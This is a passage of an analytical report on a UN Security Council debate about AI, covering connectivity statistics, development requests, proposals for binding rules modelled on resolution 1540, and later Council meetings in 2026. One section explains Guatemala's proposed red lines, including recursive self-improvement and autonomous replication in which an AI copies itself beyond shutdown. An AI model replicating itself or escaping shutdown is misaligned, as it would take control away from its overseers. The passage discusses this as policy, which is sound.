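Attaf said that internet coverage is 38 per cent in Africa and more than 68 per cent globally. These figures match those in *Internet use continues to grow, but universality remains elusive* (2024), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. But they are the percentages of people who use the internet, and coverage is much higher. According to ITU, mobile broadband reached 86 per cent of Africa's population in 2024, and 70 per cent lived within range of a 4G network.

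Most Africans who are offline already have a signal, so they are offline for other reasons. Treating 38 per cent as the share who live within reach of a network wrongly suggests that the continent mainly needs more masts.

Newer figures also show a gap between coverage and use. By November 2026, mobile broadband covered 92 per cent of Africans, but only 28 per cent used mobile internet on their own device, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). The main obstacles were the price of devices, a lack of digital skills, and too little relevant local content. The figures come from the GSMA, an association of mobile operators, which has an interest in showing that its members' networks aren't the problem, but ITU found a similar gap.

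It is harder to say whether Africa's gap with the rest of the world is closing. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives 36 per cent for Africa and 74 per cent for the world. The African figure is lower than in the previous edition, probably because ITU recalculates earlier years when new data arrive. The same publication raises the world figure for 2024 from 68 to 71 per cent. The share for the least developed countries also fell by a point between the two editions, even though ITU reported annual growth of 7.4 per cent there. For 2026, ITU (2026) estimates that 76 per cent of the world's population is online but only 32 per cent in low-income countries. On an ITU index that also covers affordability and data traffic, Africa scored 59 out of 100 in 2026 against a world average of 79, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but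 gaps remain*.

Attaf also said that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. Wang and Wang (2026) reported in *报告称非洲数字化进程有进展 互联网使用鸿沟仍突出* that the GSMA now rates ten of 54 African countries as strong on digital development and policy, up from three in 2024. The match with Attaf's figure appears to be a coincidence, because the GSMA scores more than regulation.

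His most important figure for the argument about dependence was that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He gave no source, and the share of capacity would depend on whether one counts buildings, electricity or chips. Location is also a poor guide to control, because a foreign company could double Africa's share by building data centres there and still decide who uses them. Getting more Africans online would benefit them but would not reduce their dependence on foreign AI, and might increase it.

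### What poorer states asked for

The requests were more specific than the arguments, except about who would pay.

| State | Request | Who would pay or act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maldives | A "global window" through which small islands get computing power, safe models and cheap finance | Not stated |
| Burundi | Transfer of knowledge and technology, fair North–South partnerships | Richer countries, by implication |
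| Venezuela | Technology transfer, predictable funding and training, with no sanctions | Not stated |
| Indonesia | Technology transfer, shared knowledge, equal access | Not stated |
| Kenya | Investment in regional skills in AI and cybersecurity | The Council and the wider international community |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Digital tracing of the minerals used in AI | Not stated |
| Uzbekistan | A mechanism for sharing applied AI in health, education and industry | Not stated |
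| Cambodia | Training and other capacity building | UN members, companies and universities |

The Maldives gave the clearest explanation of how it would use the help. Its foreign minister spoke of AI tutors where teachers are scarce, diagnostic tools for a small medical staff, and computer models of the islands to study climate risks. He also wanted to detect unpaid customs duties and police the country's waters. He asked for "concessional" finance, meaning finance on easier terms than the market offers. Some of these projects, most obviously the customs one, might pay for themselves, and a lender could start with those.

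Technology transfer is difficult because companies, not governments, own most of the advanced models and chips. A government that promised to transfer them would have to pay its companies or compel them, and Burundi, Venezuela and Indonesia did not say which they expected. Open models avoid this problem because anyone may download them. Chile pointed to Latam-GPT, an open multilingual model for Latin America, and Switzerland to Apertus, whose training data is about 40 per cent non-English. A country still needs computers, electricity and skilled people to run such a model, which is why the Maldives asked for computing power as well as models.

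Uzbekistan's mechanism, which its president had proposed to the General Assembly that same week, would let countries share AI systems that already work. This looks cheaper, but a diagnostic tool trained on one country's patients may do worse on another's, so somebody would have to pay for local testing.

The Congolese minister for higher education, Marie-Thérèse Sombo Ayanne, asked for digital tracing of minerals. Her country supplies minerals used in electronics, and she said that one aim of the war on its territory is to seize them. Tracing would record where a mineral came from, so that buyers could refuse what armed groups had taken. It only works if buyers do refuse and smugglers can't mix their ore with legal supplies. Guterres had also warned that competition over critical minerals creates new tensions. Rwanda, which had signed an American-brokered agreement with Congo in June 2025,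 spoke earlier in the sitting and did not mention minerals.

Some regions had already begun making their own AI plans. African states adopted a continental AI strategy and an African Digital Compact in 2024, and Kabba said the strategy provides for strong research institutions and more investment in young people. Guyana's minister described a policy roadmap that Caribbean countries are drawing up with support from a regional task force. Trinidad and Tobago asked for knowledge and resources so that small states could use AI and defend themselves against it. Regional plans make sense for countries too small to afford a large data centre alone, but none of these speakers said how much their plans would cost.

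### Money and offers

Guterres told the Council that he had recently presented a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity in developing countries, and he urged governments to support it. Kabba cited the report in his speech, and Pakistan's defence minister also hoped for more UN work on capacity building. No speaker pledged a sum in the debate.

The Maldives called the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue an essential first step and said that states must now direct resources to implementation. Neither body is responsible for distributing money or computers.

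Individual governments made other offers. Portugal mentioned a digital fellowship programme it runs with the UN, and Australia mentioned its work on digital infrastructure and training in its region. China gave a number for its programmes but no budget or timetable. India announced the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi for 19–20 February 2026, the first in the global South. Its speaker said that access to technology for development must not be restricted, and that the summit would "showcase" AI's role in inclusive growth. He did not mention funding.

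## Binding rules and the Security Council's own role

Most speakers wanted general rules for AI, and many wanted the Security Council to help make or enforce them. Their proposals ranged from regular briefings, which the Council could begin within weeks, to legal duties for every country.

The least demanding proposals would only keep the Council better informed. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on developments in AI that affect peace and security. She also wanted the Council to discuss the risks to civilians, humanitarian aid and UN staff. This would be easy to arrange, because procedural decisions, such as whom to invite, need only nine of the fifteen votes and no member can veto them.

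Sierra Leone's proposed mapping of military AI could give the Secretary-General material to report, since it would cover both how widely armies use AI and its effects in conflicts. Burundi's foreign minister, Édouard Bizimana, wanted an international group of experts to work with UN agencies, research centres and governments to assess the risks AI poses to peace. This sounds like the Scientific Panel that the General Assembly had set up a month earlier, but the Assembly limited the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, so experts who studied military AI would be going beyond what either covers.

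### Proposals for standards

Somalia's president wanted the Council to champion guidelines for AI in all peacekeeping and security operations, covering privacy, biased algorithms and the protection of vulnerable groups. Guyana and Burundi suggested including AI in the mandates of peace operations, which the Council could do mission by mission. Bias could misdirect a mission that used software to predict where violence might break out. If the data came mostly from towns with good phone coverage, the mission could send patrols away from the villages that need them most.

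Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, called for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, based on principles such as human control, non-discrimination and traceability. Traceability roughly means that someone can reconstruct how a system produced its result. He said that the companies behind large models could not go on escaping public scrutiny, and that the Council must promote independent audits. The Maldives wanted independent audits of high-risk systems.

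Neither country said who would conduct the audits or what would happen to a system that failed. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is much weaker than an inspector with a legal right to see the model and its test results. Japan described a lighter arrangement that already exists, the Hiroshima AI process, which it helped launch in 2023. Companies can follow the process's international code of conduct, and since February 2025 they have had a framework for reporting whether they comply.

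Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people. States normally make the laws of war by negotiating treaties, and each government then decides whether to join. If the Council made the rules instead, Russia, which Nawrocki blamed for most of the attacks on Poland, could veto them.

Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, wanted the Council to consider a global system of governance that governments would work out together. That would be slower than a Council decision, but more countries would have a say. Cambodia supported a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General. The General Assembly approves the UN's budget, so the Council could hardly create such a body alone.

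One binding treaty on AI already exists. Lithuania, Switzerland, Georgia and Canada praised the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and countries outside Europe can join. But it excludes national defence, so it is a poor precedent for the military rules that many speakers wanted most.

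### Sanctions and Morocco's proposal

Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, said that parties to conflicts have used AI to get around the Council's sanctions, though he did not name a case. He wanted the Council to use AI to detect evasion and track ceasefire violations. Denmark said AI models could track violations by processing data from satellites, drones and sensors, and alerting UN staff when troops, vehicles or artillery moved, so that the staff would no longer depend on manual reports.

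The Council could do most of this under powers it already uses. For example, software might compare shipping records with lists of sanctioned companies and flag suspicious voyages. A person would still have to check each match, because a false one could put an innocent company out of business.

Lithuania wanted the Council to impose targeted sanctions, which usually freeze the assets of named people or ban them from travelling. It also wanted the Council to enforce legal reviews and human oversight of AI. Sanctions would require evidence of who had misused a system, which is often hard to get for a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign.

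Morocco made the most far-reaching enforcement proposal, in a single sentence. According to the UN transcript, its representative said the Council could consider an approach similar to resolution 1540 in case terrorists and other non-state actors acquired AI capabilities.

The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004. It declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace, and placed three duties on every state:

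- States must not support non-state actors who try to make, acquire or use such weapons or the means to deliver them.
- States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to help or finance them.
- States must control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

States report to a Council committee on how they carry out these duties. The resolution lets each country write its own laws and sets no automatic penalty for countries that don't.

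The first duty would apply to AI fairly easily. A state could promise not to give an armed group drone-guidance software, and other states could accuse it of breaking that promise. Yemen's representative had already accused Iran of trying to spread autonomous weapons, and said that the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports, use AI for propaganda.

The second is harder, because private companies build most advanced AI. Under resolution 1540, a non-state actor is any person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. Hardly anyone has a good reason to own a nerve agent, so a general ban on private possession does little harm. A similar ban on powerful AI would shut down most of the industry, unless governments licensed the developers. The Council could instead forbid using AI for certain purposes, such as planning a terrorist attack, but most countries' criminal laws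 probably cover those already.

The third duty is the hardest. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, explained the problem the next day, though he did not mention Morocco's proposal. He said that weapons of mass destruction are difficult to acquire, transfer and develop, whereas AI "has no physical borders". An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and the copy can cross a border over the internet without passing through customs. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no government can get all the copies back.

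States could still control some of the hardware and services that surround the software. Advanced chips and data centres are physical, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to serve a customer. Bengio told the Council that researchers were working on ways to verify agreements through software and hardware. These controls would do more to stop a group from training a large new model than from running a small one it already has.

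A resolution like this would need at least nine votes, and none of the five permanent members could vote against it, though they could abstain. Terrorism is probably the easiest subject for the Council to agree on. China wanted the Council to promote a joint response to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks. Israel opposed stigmatising military AI but also wanted states to cooperate against this misuse. The United States promoted resolution 1540 in 2004, and its opposition to central control of AI might not extend to a measure that leaves each country to write its own laws.

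The 178 UN members outside the Council would have to obey a binding resolution on AI without having voted on it. In 2004, some states, including India, complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature. That complaint would be stronger here, because nearly every country wants AI for civilian use.

### Guatemala's red lines

Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development that threatens peace. His three examples were more specific than anything else the states said about very advanced AI.

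Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which helps build the next one, perhaps faster than people can check the results. Autonomous replication means that a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help, so switching off the original no longer stops it. Martínez's last example was help in creating weapons of mass destruction, such as guiding an untrained person through making a dangerous virus.

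Self-improvement and replication could be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm, so laws against terrorists would not be enough. The Council would have to restrict what companies and governments develop. Martínez did not say exactly what the limits would be or who would monitor compliance.

The line on self-improvement would be especially hard to draw. Bengio had told the Council that companies were starting to use AI to advance AI research. A tool that corrects an engineer's code contributes a little to the next model, and a system that designs that model on its own contributes nearly everything, but there is no obvious cutoff between them. Replication is easier to test because an evaluator can put a system on an isolated network and see whether it copies itself, though a system that doesn't do so in the test might still do so elsewhere.

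Help with weapons of mass destruction also varies in degree, and even a chemistry textbook provides some. But resolution 1540 already forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors seeking these weapons, so the Council could clarify how that ban applies to AI without first deciding what to do about self-improvement.

Bengio said that he and more than 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had called for international red lines that week. No other government proposed a list in the debate, though some described similar dangers.

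Egypt's representative discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. He expected it to have knowledge beyond human capacity and to speed up science, and said states share responsibility for ensuring that its designers and users follow ethical standards. Montenegro mentioned AGI in one sentence, as a reason to value the Global Dialogue. Ecuador worried that competition over "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, would lead to an arms race.

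Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, quoted President Lukashenko's warning that AI able to teach itself could doom humankind if it got out of control. Ryzhenkov wanted states to agree as soon as possible on mechanisms for controlling it, but he did not describe any. Pirc Musar doubted that AI is intelligent, because it "hallucinates all the time", yet she agreed with Guterres that it is an existential threat. Her two views are compatible because her main worry was AI connected to weapons, where an unreliable system can do great damage.

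Russia also said that a race to develop AI without enough attention to safety could threaten humanity's future. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that hinders progress. Given that view, the United States seems unlikely to accept Guatemala's first two red lines.

### Whether the Council is the right place

Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad overregulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He preferred national laws and deals between governments. His position rules out Panama's framework more clearly than it rules out a briefing or a tool for finding sanctions evaders, because neither of those would control how anyone develops AI.

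It is reasonable to worry that an international body that licensed every large model would have too much power. But Bengio had warned the Council that AI itself could concentrate power in a few companies or countries, and national laws do little for people in other countries.

Russia found it hard to see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate. It also complained that Western states have too many seats and might use them to protect their lead in technology. Its representative said that discussing military AI in the Council was "at the very least premature" because the specialised bodies had not yet agreed even on basic terms. He also complained that the AI summits in Britain, Korea and France had left out most developing countries, and asked who would decide which uses were responsible. He welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, where every state can take part.

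The complaint about seats has some basis, since NATO countries held six of the Council's fifteen seats in September 2025 but make up only about a sixth of the UN's members. Russia, however, could veto anything those six tried to impose on it. Countries with neither a seat nor a veto have the most to fear from an unrepresentative Council.

Brazil's representative called the General Assembly the appropriate forum for making international policy on AI. India wanted states to settle questions of arms control in inclusive bodies, and mentioned the UN Disarmament Commission, which all member states can attend. Switzerland and Mexico both warned the Council against duplicating work done elsewhere, though neither objected to it discussing AI. Mexico wanted the Council to encourage technical and legal discussion of specific risks to peace.

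Singapore gave the most practical answer to these objections. Balakrishnan said the Council should use AI in its own work and give states a place to share experience and build confidence. He added that an incident involving AI could easily cause a misunderstanding between states, then a miscalculation and open conflict, and that the Council might need to coordinate the response. If a software failure caused one state's drone to attack a neighbour's patrol, for example, the two governments would need help within hours, while the General Assembly could spend several years debating rules for drones. The Council can meet at short notice, though a permanent member could block action if it or an ally had sent the drone.

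Estonia's foreign minister wanted the Council to recognise AI as integral to its core mandate, because AI now affects every area of security. Canada argued that the Council's authority makes it uniquely able to apply the principles of the UN Charter to the digital world and affirm that international law covers AI. Its representative said this could then guide the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly had already affirmed that international law covers military AI, so a Council statement would add more authority than new content. Canada's plan is also poorly suited to military AI, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue deals with it.

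### What followed

The Council returned to AI several times in 2026. On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, it held a briefing on terrorism. Speakers were expected to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Members also planned to issue their first presidential statement on terrorism since 2021. Negotiations were reportedly tense because members disagreed about which groups to name and about new wording on technology. If members struggled to agree on a non-binding text on terrorism, a binding resolution on AI, modelled on resolution 1540, would be harder still.

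On 29 October the Council held an open debate on shipping. According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for that date, the debate covered cheap drones, autonomous vessels, cyberattacks and the use of new technology to protect sea lanes.

Latvia kept its promise to bring AI back to the Council. It took its seat in January 2026 and held the presidency for the first time in November. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named Ukraine and new technologies as its priorities in *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). On 24 November the Council held a high-level open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. President Edgars Rinkēvičs gave Latvia's statement, published as *Valsts prezidenta Edgara Rinkēviča paziņojums Latvijas Republikas vārdā* (2026).

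Guterres told the members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for 24 November reported. Six days earlier, the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security had met for the first time. The group comes closest to what Slovenia and Burundi had asked for, but Burundi wanted research centres involved, and such groups usually consist of the members' own diplomats.

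None of these meetings is known to have produced a Council resolution on AI. UN News mentioned none in its background facts for the November debate, and the only earlier Council position it cited was from 2021, when members recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping.

The new permanent UN body on information security, Russia's preferred forum for discussing AI-assisted cyberattacks, also began work. It held its first substantive meeting in New York on 20–24 July 2026, led by El Salvador's ambassador, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Delegates discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law and help for countries with weaker defences. One of the body's working groups deals with emerging threats and the effects of new technology.

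The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. It had already scheduled the first Global Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.
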